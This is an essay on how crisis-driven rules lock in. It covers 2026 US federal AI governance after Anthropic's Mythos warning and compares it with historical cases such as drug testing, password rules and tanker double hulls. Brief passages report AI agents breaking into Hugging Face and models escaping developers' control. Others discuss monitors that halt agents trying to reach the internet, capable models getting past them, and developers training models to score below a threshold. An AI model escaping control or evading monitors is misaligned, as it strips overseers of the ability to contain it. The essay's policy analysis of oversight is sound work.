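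In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the public. The model could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time an attacker needs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, the model had found thousands of flaws by June. Anthropic gave a small number of companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

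Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, calls the decision to hold back Mythos a first and a wake-up call for government. But OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 over fears of misuse, with little effect on federal policy. Mythos had a large effect, although no disaster had happened. The alarm was based on a forecast of harm, and most of the evidence came from the company that built the model.

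President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and three days later signed another that in effect ended requirements for safety testing, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. After Mythos, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, led the work on a new policy, and in April she and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials wanted federal agencies to use the model to test their own networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). But on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

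The review of models in the executive order was largely based on existing arrangements and proposals. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with leading laboratories to test models before release. Outside experts had also proposed a short period in which the government could try out a new model first.

### The cancelled order and the signed one

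On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The draft due to be signed would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China.

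Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes it as a narrowed version of the first, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both descriptions are fair, because little changed except the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Axios credits Sacks and another official with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, but the leaked draft already had that clause in the same words.

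Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days are counted back from that planned release, although many accounts say they are counted back from public release. The order sets no minimum, so officials could have access for only a few days.

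The Brennan Center asks what happens if agency testers and the developer disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it. The order gives the government no veto, so the developer decides.

The scheme is easier to run with a 30-day review than with a 90-day one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at any one time with a 90-day review and about two with a 30-day review.

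Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to protect their networks and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute repairs. These measures are likely to remain useful for longer than the review of models, because they reduce the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker uses.

### A classified threshold

The order covers AI models based on their cyber capabilities. National security agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to be covered.

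This metric avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, since a model that becomes dangerous through better algorithms will still score highly. The threshold is also much easier to change than the numbers in state law, because the NSA director can move it without a vote or a public comment period, and the president can withdraw the whole order with a signature.

Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it is any good. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, includes the objection that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers will not know whether the order covers the model they are training. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help some of them. There is a case for secrecy, because a published test could show attackers what to aim for, and developers could train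 their models to score below the threshold. But nobody outside government can compare a secret benchmark with a better method, so it could go out of date without outsiders being able to point this out.

The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. This scope follows from the April warning, much as the 1966 drug guidelines focused on the days of pregnancy when thalidomide caused harm.

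The order has no expiry date.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Companies in allied countries that had been using the models for cyber defence also lost access.

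The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that no such review was required.

On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and cooperate on future releases.

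Export licences are an old technique, but officials used this one without a published test for when a model needs a licence or when it may go back on sale. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". He argues that companies are free on paper to release their models but in practice must meet standards that officials devise in secret. The episode supports his argument. The control lasted eighteen days, too short a time to become locked in, but the department showed that it can stop a release by letter, and other developers now have to plan for that.

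### The September accord

Incidents followed the warnings over the summer. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and there were also whistleblower reports and admissions that models had escaped their developers' control. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders calling for the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

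Senators were already negotiating a draft bill. It included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November elections.

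On the same day, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The accord is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the aim was to address public fears about AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was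 "still under discussion".

The accord gave no dates, but the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

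| Instrument | Technique or metric | Who can change it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | Classified test of cyber capabilities, with voluntary early access | The NSA director for the threshold, the president for the order | None |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic (12 June) | Export licence | The Commerce Department | Lifted on 30 June |
| Joint Commitment (29 September) | Internal controls and outside audits | The White House and the six companies | None, but first deadlines in December and January |

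### What an outside auditor can check

The accord borrows its main ideas from company accounting, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But accountants who audit controls under section 404 work to a common standard, which the audit board took twenty months to adopt. The AI companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor may well start with no written standard to check against, and there may later be six different sets.

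Auditors can already check whether a company follows its own procedures. If a company says that an automatic monitor halts any agent that tries to reach the internet from a test environment, an auditor can sample last quarter's test runs and check whether the monitor was on for each. Certification firms do similar work under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard deals with a company's management, so the certificate is little evidence of how a particular model will behave.

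It is much harder to check whether the monitor would stop a capable model that was trying to get past it. The auditor can have testers attack the monitor for two weeks, and it is somewhat reassuring if they fail, but nobody knows how much that proves about next year's model, which may be better at the task than the testers. Specialist groups and government institutes now run such tests for companies, but they have not agreed on which tests to run, how long to try, or what counts as a pass. The auditor's opinion on this part will therefore depend mostly on its own judgement.

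The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as they do for their financial accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a similar proposal relies on a private industry of assessors that would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories to examine.

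Since the accord isn't law, the companies can drop a poor audit method whenever they like. The risk of lock-in would come later, if Congress turns the steps into law, as the accord suggests it might. Congress would probably copy whatever the auditors are doing by then, as OSHA copied the hygienists' list. Audit firms would also have a financial interest in keeping those methods.

### The bills in Congress

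*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
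| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet standards that the government sets | A company needs approval before it releases a model | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most room to change techniques, because verifiers could adopt better tests without waiting for a new federal standard. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, cited this flexibility in supporting the bill's earlier version. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, its co-founder Andrew Freedman said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", but that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would. Such a market depends on verifiers competing to be accurate, and if companies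 choose their own verifiers, they may prefer lenient ones.

The MONITOR Act would write into law something close to what the administration did to Anthropic in June, but with verifiers and an approval process instead of a letter. It carries the greatest risk of the three of leading to the outcome Sacks feared in May. A licensing system needs a test that a model can pass or fail, and there is no agreed test yet.

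The SAFE AI Act relies on a more familiar technique, since bank supervisors already station examiners permanently in the largest American banks. The government would still have to compete with the companies to recruit enough qualified evaluators. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Companies disagree about how to measure that growth, and CAISI, not Congress, would settle such questions. Jacobs said the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues list no sunset clause in any of the three bills.

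In June, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act proposed to override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three-year limit was the only expiry date in this year's proposals. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft's safety provisions the best federal proposal so far but judged that the override made the draft harmful overall. A three-year override is less drastic than a permanent one, but it would still have stopped states from trying other designs when people know least about which designs work.

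Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety provisions into the first FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

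### Objections to haste and to delay

The sharpest dispute about timing predated the federal instruments. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that cancelling the May ceremony left access to models to informal deals and would force the White House to improvise under pressure when an AI-based attack came. They thought the cancellation did not protect companies from regulation, and that the choice was between rules people could debate now and rules written in a panic later.

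Trump had already signed the order when the Commerce Department issued its letter to Anthropic, three weeks after the cancellation. No other agency reviewed the letter, which seems to support their argument. But officials used an emergency power even though a voluntary scheme had been adopted, though not yet set up.

Critics of haste worry more about what voluntary schemes lead to. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, expects that the order's provisions may be adopted in procurement standards, industry guidance and private contracts. A company could then find the 30-day review hard to avoid even though no law requires it. This outcome seems more likely than the formal licensing regime Sacks warned of. It also seems harder to reverse, because each contract would have to be changed separately.

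Others fear that a weak law would be worse than none. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could forestall stronger rules by using up the current chance to legislate. Kingdon's account of short windows for legislation gives the argument some support. So does the history of drug law, since Congress left a gap for experimental drugs in 1938 and closed it only after thalidomide.

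Hashim mainly objects that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, companies would have until September 2028 to comply with them. The federal response so far, from the announcement of Mythos to the December deadlines, took eight months. But 18 months is short by regulatory standards. The audit board took longer on its first standard, and TSA had to rewrite its hurried pipeline rules within a year.

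The order in which the bill's parts would take effect is a bigger problem than the length of the delay. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a model, but the government's standards and evaluators would come later. For the first year and a half, a secretary who wanted to stop a release would have little more evidence than the department had in June. Having evaluators start sooner, even with provisional tests, would give the secretary some evidence.

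## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the older rules have a history of revision, but the federal AI instruments of 2026 are too new to have much of one. The table lists both, with OSHA's exposure limits for comparison. A revision counts as substantive here if it changed the technique or metric, or who has to use it. A new deadline does not count.

| Case | Trigger | Technique or metric | Instrument level | Years to first substantive revision | What made revision possible |
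|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests for drugs | Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Animal tests before human trials, with two species for birth defects | Statute (1962), with details in guidance (1966) | 54 for the guidance, 60 for the statute | Newer test methods and a long campaign |
| Two clinical trials | Thalidomide | Two controlled trials per drug | The FDA's reading of the 1962 statute | 35 | The FDA's freedom to make exceptions, and pressure from patients |
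| Audits of internal controls | Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Auditing Standard No. 2 | Audit board's standard (2004) under a statute (2002) | 3 for the standard, 8 for the statute | Complaints about cost, and a single regulator to persuade |
| Bank trading losses | Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Stressed value-at-risk | International standard (2009), then national law | 7 on paper; none in force in the US, EU or UK after 17 | Agreement in Basel, though countries have delayed |
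| Pipelines | Colonial shutdown, 2021 | Password resets, weekly scans, fixed deadlines for updates | Emergency directive | 1 | An expiry date and about 100 companies to satisfy |
| Government software | SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Signed statements by suppliers | Budget-office memo (2022) under an executive order | 3, by withdrawal | A new administration |
| AI compute thresholds | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Executive order, EU law, state statutes | 1 for the order, by revocation; none for the rest | A new administration |
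| AI cyber capabilities | Anthropic's warning, April 2026 | Classified test | Executive order | None after six months | – |
| Workplace exposure limits | No disaster | The hygienists' list of 1968 | Agency regulation (1971) | None for most limits after 55 | A court struck down the one general revision |

### Instrument level and the speed of revision

Rules below the level of statute have generally changed sooner than statutes. TSA rewrote its directive after a year, while the drug statute's phrase about animal tests lasted sixty years. Section 404 offers the cleanest comparison because both levels were part of the same response to the same scandals. The audit board replaced its method in three years, while Congress took eight to exempt the smallest companies.

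Bank capital is the main exception. Most large trading banks still calculate capital under the 2009 patch, even though the Basel Committee's standards have no legal force and should therefore be easy to change. How hard a standard is to change seems to depend as much on how many bodies have to agree as on its legal force, which would also help explain why the guidance on testing for birth defects in two species lasted so long.

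The comparison also has a flaw that more careful dating would not fix. The statutes in the table are mostly old and the directives are new, and a rule written in 2021 has not had time to last sixty years. Officials may also choose a temporary instrument when they already suspect the rule will have to change. In that case, the instrument's low legal level partly reflects their doubts and explains less of the speed of revision than it appears to.

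### Do metrics age faster than techniques?

Several metrics no longer measure what they originally did, even where the numbers have stayed the same. With better algorithms, 10²⁶ operations can train a far more capable AI model than in 2023. The SEC's $700 million threshold for the largest companies covers about twice the share of companies that it did in 2005.

By contrast, a p-value below 0.05 means the same today as it did in 1962, because it directly measures what the FDA wants to limit, the chance of a false success. Counts of computing operations and market values drift because regulators use them as stand-ins for something else, such as how dangerous a model is or how large a company is relative to the market. Value-at-risk has not drifted, but it ignored the size of rare losses from the start.

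Techniques have often lasted better. The controlled trial is still the best general way to find out whether a drug works. The pipeline measures are the exception. They failed because they were designed for office computers and were already wrong for many control systems when TSA issued them.

However, regulators do not revise outdated metrics any sooner. The direction of the drift determines who complains. The SEC's threshold gradually drew in more companies, which lobbied for relief, while the compute thresholds exempt increasingly capable models, whose developers have no reason to object.

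### Haste and off-the-shelf drafting

Congress and the White House adopted most of these rules from existing proposals, including the requirement to prove that drugs work, section 404 and the software ingredient lists. The speed at which a rule was written poorly predicts how long it stayed useful. Congress hurriedly added the 1938 requirement to prove that drugs are safe, and its wording is still in the statute because it fits any method of testing. The audit board spent twenty months on its first standard and had to replace it three years later. The difference lies mainly in how much each text specified. A rule that sets a general duty can accommodate better techniques later, even if it was written in a hurry, but a rule that lists each step cannot, however carefully it was prepared. The pipeline directive of July 2021 was both hurried and detailed, and it lasted only a year in that form.

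### Conventions that outlast the law

The two-trial convention, animal testing and the 10²⁶ threshold have all outlasted a change in the law behind them.

By contrast, few of the companies exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on their internal controls pay for one. The likely reason is that a small listed company usually loses nothing by skipping the opinion, whereas a drug company that skips a rabbit study risks a long delay. Conventions seem to outlast the law where someone who can turn a company down still expects them to be followed.

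### Password rules: lock-in without a disaster

Until recently, many people had to choose passwords with a capital letter, a number and a symbol, and replace them every few months. Much of that practice goes back to an eight-page appendix by Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, the US standards institute. Burr wrote it in 2003, and NIST published it in June 2004. It was part of the technical guidance NIST supplied after the White House budget office told agencies in December 2003 to decide how sure they needed to be of who was using their online services, and no break-in or scandal prompted it.

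The appendix estimated how hard a password is to guess in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. An eight-character password made up by a person scored 18 bits: 4 for the first character and 2 for each of the other seven. Requiring capitals and symbols could add 6 bits, which meant the appendix treated the rule as making passwords up to 64 times harder to guess. Even then the total was 24 bits, or about 17 million guesses, compared with about 6 quadrillion for eight characters picked at random from a keyboard.

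Burr had almost no data behind these numbers. He asked NIST's administrators for real passwords to study, but they refused on privacy grounds. He relied mostly on a single white paper from the 1980s, according to a press article reposted as Infowarrior's *The Guy Who Invented Those Annoying Password Rules Now Regrets Wasting Your Time*. The appendix called its estimates rough and warned that people would tend to put the required characters at the beginning or end. People did this, choosing "Password1!" instead of "password", and attackers learned to try that early.

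Organisations adopted the rules without the caveats. MacDailyNews' *The man who wrote those password rules has a new tip* (2017) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s description of the document as the "go-to guide" for federal agencies, universities and large companies. Reilly (2017) reports in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* that organisations also took from it the advice to change passwords every 90 days.

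Good evidence came in 2010, after hackers had leaked 32 million passwords from the company RockYou. Matt Weir and colleagues ran cracking programs on leaked passwords and found that NIST's scores did not predict which ones would be cracked. The same year, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change passwords regularly. Given an old password, their program found a later one within three seconds for 41 percent of accounts, so forced changes gave little protection against anyone who already had an old password.

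NIST reissued its guidance in 2011 and 2013 and kept the old estimates both times. In 2015 Britain's security agency advised against regular password changes. NIST published a complete rewrite in June 2017. It largely followed the British advice, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers. NIST now advised organisations not to require mixtures of characters or routine changes, and to check new passwords against lists of leaked ones. Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal* that summer, "Much of what I did I now regret."

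*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) changes "should not" to "shall not" and requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only check. NIST needed almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments to finish the revision, so even guidance can be slow to change when many organisations depend on it.

The first revision of NIST's password rules took thirteen years, seven of them after researchers had shown that the method was poor, even though NIST could amend the document without a vote. The rules took a few minutes from each of hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had much reason to write to NIST. NIST's guidance never stopped private companies from dropping the rules, but auditors and contracts often did. Version 4 of the payment-card industry's security standard, published in 2022, still calls for a password change every 90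 days in some systems that rely on a password alone.

Like OSHA's exposure limits, password rules are therefore a case of long persistence without a crisis. Habit, contracts and inattention can keep a poor method in use without a crisis, though a crisis may speed its adoption.

### Double hulls after the *Exxon Valdez*

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001) ranks the spill 26th among tanker accidents of the previous quarter-century, but it had by far the greatest effect on American policy. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls and set dates for retiring the older ships.

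A single-hulled tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer and leaves an empty space between the two, about two metres wide on a large ship, so a rock that tears the outer hull may not reach the oil.

The oil industry asked Congress to wait for a National Academy of Sciences comparison of tanker designs, expected in November 1990. Writing for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, O'Keefe argued in *Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* that acting earlier would "effectively freeze tanker design technology at present levels". He also put the cost of refitting existing tankers at $16.6 billion, so the industry had a financial reason to want a delay as well. Congress chose the double hull three months before the study was due. The evidence was incomplete, but the choice was reasonable. The study compared 17 designs, and although none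 was best in every accident, the double hull was among the best for its cost, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

The main rival to the double hull was the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides but a single bottom, and a watertight deck about halfway up its cargo tanks. It relies on the pressure of the sea to keep the oil in. Suppose a loaded ship's bottom lies 20 metres below the surface and the oil in its tanks stands 28 metres high. A cubic metre of seawater weighs about 1,025 kilograms and one of crude oil about 860, so at the bottom the oil presses on each square metre with about 24,100 kilograms (28 × 860) and the sea pushes back with 20,500 (20 × 1,025). If the bottom of an ordinary single-hulled tank breaks, oil runs out until the column has dropped to about 23.8 metres, a loss of 15 percent. With a mid-deck, the lower tank holds only 14 metres of oil, which presses with about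 12,000 kilograms, so the sea flows in and most of the oil stays.

In a light grounding, a double hull spills nothing, while a mid-deck ship, which has a single bottom, may lose a little oil. In a severe grounding that tears both layers of a double hull, the mid-deck ship may lose less. Which design is better overall depends on the metric. A study for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, found the two equivalent in total oil lost, according to *Double Hull Update*, a 1992 MarineLink article by two Coast Guard staff. The Coast Guard gave more weight to the chance of losing no oil because it reads the Clean Water Act as forbidding any discharge.

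In March 1992 the IMO adopted rules that required double hulls but accepted the mid-deck as an alternative. The United States withheld its agreement, objecting that nobody had built or tested a mid-deck tanker. *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* (Knott, 1993) quotes Bill Gray, a shipping executive who favoured the mid-deck, on the "535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress" who had chosen the double hull.

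Accounts differ on whether the Coast Guard could have approved the mid-deck design for American waters. The Transportation Research Board describes the law as allowing equivalent designs. But the statute allows them only for vessels under 5,000 gross tons, and the Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) states that accepting any alternative would require amending the Act. The Coast Guard did not ask for an amendment. It had told Congress in 1992 that it had found no equivalent to the double hull in groundings.

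By 2001 IMO had approved the mid-deck design and a Swedish variant, but nobody had built either. A tanker of either design could not have called at American ports and would have been harder to sell. The American statute had in effect set the design for the world, even though the international rule allowed a choice.

Congress asked for a better way to compare designs, and the Transportation Research Board's committee proposed one in 2001. The committee estimated that harm grows much more slowly than the size of a spill, so a spill of 50 million gallons does only about eight times as much damage as one of 500,000. Avoiding a spill of 200,000 gallons can therefore prevent more harm than cutting one from 70 million to 60 million. This supports the Coast Guard's emphasis on accidents that spill nothing, and probably favours the double hull. The committee could not test the mid-deck because it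 had no alternative design that was detailed enough. In 2004 Congress told the Coast Guard to publish an index for such comparisons, but large tankers must still have double hulls.

### How much double hulls reduced spills

Oil spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but double hulls contributed little at first. A National Academies committee noted in *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) that the first compulsory retirements of single-hulled ships came only in 1995. It credited the earlier fall to better inspections and to owners' fear of the much higher liability imposed by the Act that required double hulls. The committee's modelling still found that a well-designed double hull would greatly reduce the oil lost in a collision or grounding.

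Later studies had data from ships in service. Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modelled the number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for oil traffic, oil prices, repair costs and the number and size of tankers. Both the higher liability and the growing share of double hulls had a statistically significant effect. However, they had to use figures for the world's tankers rather than for those that visited the United States. The share of double hulls also rose while shipping was improving in other ways, so the effect of double hulls is hard to separate from that of the other improvements. Glen (2010), in *Modelling the impact of double hull technology on oil spill numbers*, used worldwide counts from 1970 to 2005 to estimate how many spills double hulls had prevented, and found no significant effect from changes in regulation.

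An analysis of individual accidents avoids part of this problem by comparing only ships that had accidents. In Coast Guard records from 2001 to 2008, double hulls reduced the average spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. Double hulls may still have saved more oil on barges, which accounted for about half the oil spilled from vessels in American waters between 1991 and 1995, while tankers accounted for about a tenth. At those shares, for every 100 gallons spilled, the reductions would prevent about 10 from barges and 6 from tankers.

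Individual cases fit these results. In 2009 the double-hulled tanker *SKS Satilla* struck a sunken oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and spilled nothing despite a huge gash in its hull, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014). Worldwide, tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes have fallen by over 90 percent since the 1970s, with little change in the past decade, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* by ITOPF, a group tanker owners fund to help with spills. ITOPF counted six such spills in 2025. Much of the fall came before double hulls were common, so they explain only part of it.

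The National Academies committee estimated that double-hulled ships cost 9 to 17 percent more to build and 5 to 13 percent more to run, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil carried. Some ships that met every rule were also poorly designed. Where a single cargo tank spanned the ship's full width, an accident released about twice as much oil on average as it would have with the tanks divided lengthwise, and four of the nineteen designs the committee examined could become unstable while loading. More than half of the smaller double-hulled tankers had such tanks. IMO dealt with stability in a rule that took effect in 1999, and later limited the expected outflow from new tankers. Congress had set the general design, but engineers could still correct the details through lower-level rules.

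The double hull has been compulsory for 36 years, consistent with how slowly statutes change. It does not meet the test for lock-in, because nobody has shown that the mid-deck or any other design is better. A technique that Congress fixed in haste can still be a good one, and the danger that grounding poses to a hull has hardly changed since 1989. But the law also removed most of the reason to build ships of rival designs, which might have shown that one was better.

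### The selection problem

Most of the rules in the table are famous because they caused trouble. Scholars and journalists write about a rule when companies complain about it, a court strikes it down or its author apologises. Rules that work attract much less attention. For example, after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982 and killed seven people in the Chicago area, the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging within weeks. That rule is still in force with modest changes, and there is no large literature on whether it is locked in.

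Studying locked-in rules more often than others can make lock-in look much more common than it is. Suppose that governments wrote 100 rules after crises and 20 of them became locked in. If researchers study 80 percent of the locked-in rules and 10 percent of the others, they will study 16 locked-in rules and 8 others. Two-thirds of the cases in the literature will then show lock-in, although the true rate is one in five.

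Rules that disappear quickly can also be missing from the cases, which would instead make crisis rules look more lasting than they are. Few people remember an emergency order that an agency withdrew after a month, unless it concerned something as prominent as Anthropic's models. The newest AI rules are also hard to assess, because no one can yet tell whether a year-old threshold will last twenty years.

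The cases can show how a rule becomes hard to change and which features made change easier in a particular instance, but not how often crises produce bad rules or whether crisis rules do worse than others. Answering those questions would take a sample that includes successful rules, forgotten rules, and rules from ordinary years. Only a few statistical studies of legislation have tried anything like this.

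## Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, the critic of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, wants Congress to put an expiry date on the financial laws it passes after crises. In 2024 she published a statistical test of part of the iron law, the general claim behind her proposal. Congress has already set expiry dates on laws about surveillance, insurance, guns and voting, so there is also a record of how they work in practice.

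### Romano's argument

Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, builds her case on four premises:

1. Congress passes major financial laws after crises, when it knows little about what went wrong.
2. It has no time to write something new, so it adopts existing proposals that often fit the problem badly.
3. Financial markets keep changing, so even a good rule can stop working.
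4. Financial laws are hard to amend, because so many people in Congress can block a change.

Firms can also come to like a law they once opposed. Romano quotes a 2015 interview in which Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business", because new competitors struggle to meet the cost.

She concludes that a law passed in a crisis should carry a sunset clause, so that the law and the regulations made under it expire unless Congress re-enacts them. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin compare sunsetting to evolution, in which mutation and recombination rework existing material. They expect Congress to use the deadline mainly to improve a law. The argument therefore depends on Congress deciding better the second time, when it has more information and the panic is over.

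Romano thinks an expiry date should come with a fixed timetable, expert advice and a streamlined vote on whether to keep or change the law. She would also have regulators try out rules as experiments. One candidate is the requirement in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 that firms that turn risky mortgages into securities keep 5 percent of them, so that they share in any losses. Romano objects that banks already held large amounts of these securities before 2008, and that the resulting losses helped cause the crisis. If so, the rule could make banks less safe, and she thinks an experiment and a later review could settle the question.

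Slow rulemaking can also make an early review impractical. Four years after the Dodd–Frank Act passed, agencies had missed 45 percent of its 280 rulemaking deadlines and had finished only about half of the 398 rules it required, so there would have been little to examine in a review at five years. Romano replies that lobbyists would fight less hard over a rule they could challenge again later, and that if an agency cannot finish a rule in several years, Congress probably asked for something unworkable.

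Romano's inference from delay is doubtful. Banks argued for years to postpone the rules that would replace value-at-risk, and nobody took this as proof that value-at-risk was good enough. Under a sunset clause, a firm that disliked a rule could delay it and then cite the delay as a reason to let the law expire. Romano would let Congress postpone the review until the rules had been in force for some time, which would reduce the incentive to delay.

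### The test of 25 banking laws

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested whether important banking laws follow crises and whether those laws differ from others. She used three American banking crises identified by economists: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91) and the global financial crisis (2007–10). She took her laws from a list by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and kept only those specifically about banking, which excluded Sarbanes–Oxley. This left 25 statutes passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted ten of them as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a crisis or within two years of its end.

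Her first test, a runs test, treats each year as a coin toss, with heads for a year in which Congress passed a crisis-driven statute. A run is a streak of the same result, so heads-heads-tails-tails has two runs and heads-tails-heads-tails has four. Ten heads scattered at random over those 84 years would usually give about nineteen runs. The real sequence has about a dozen because the statutes cluster, and Romano puts the probability of this happening by chance below 1 percent. The other fifteen statutes showed no such pattern.

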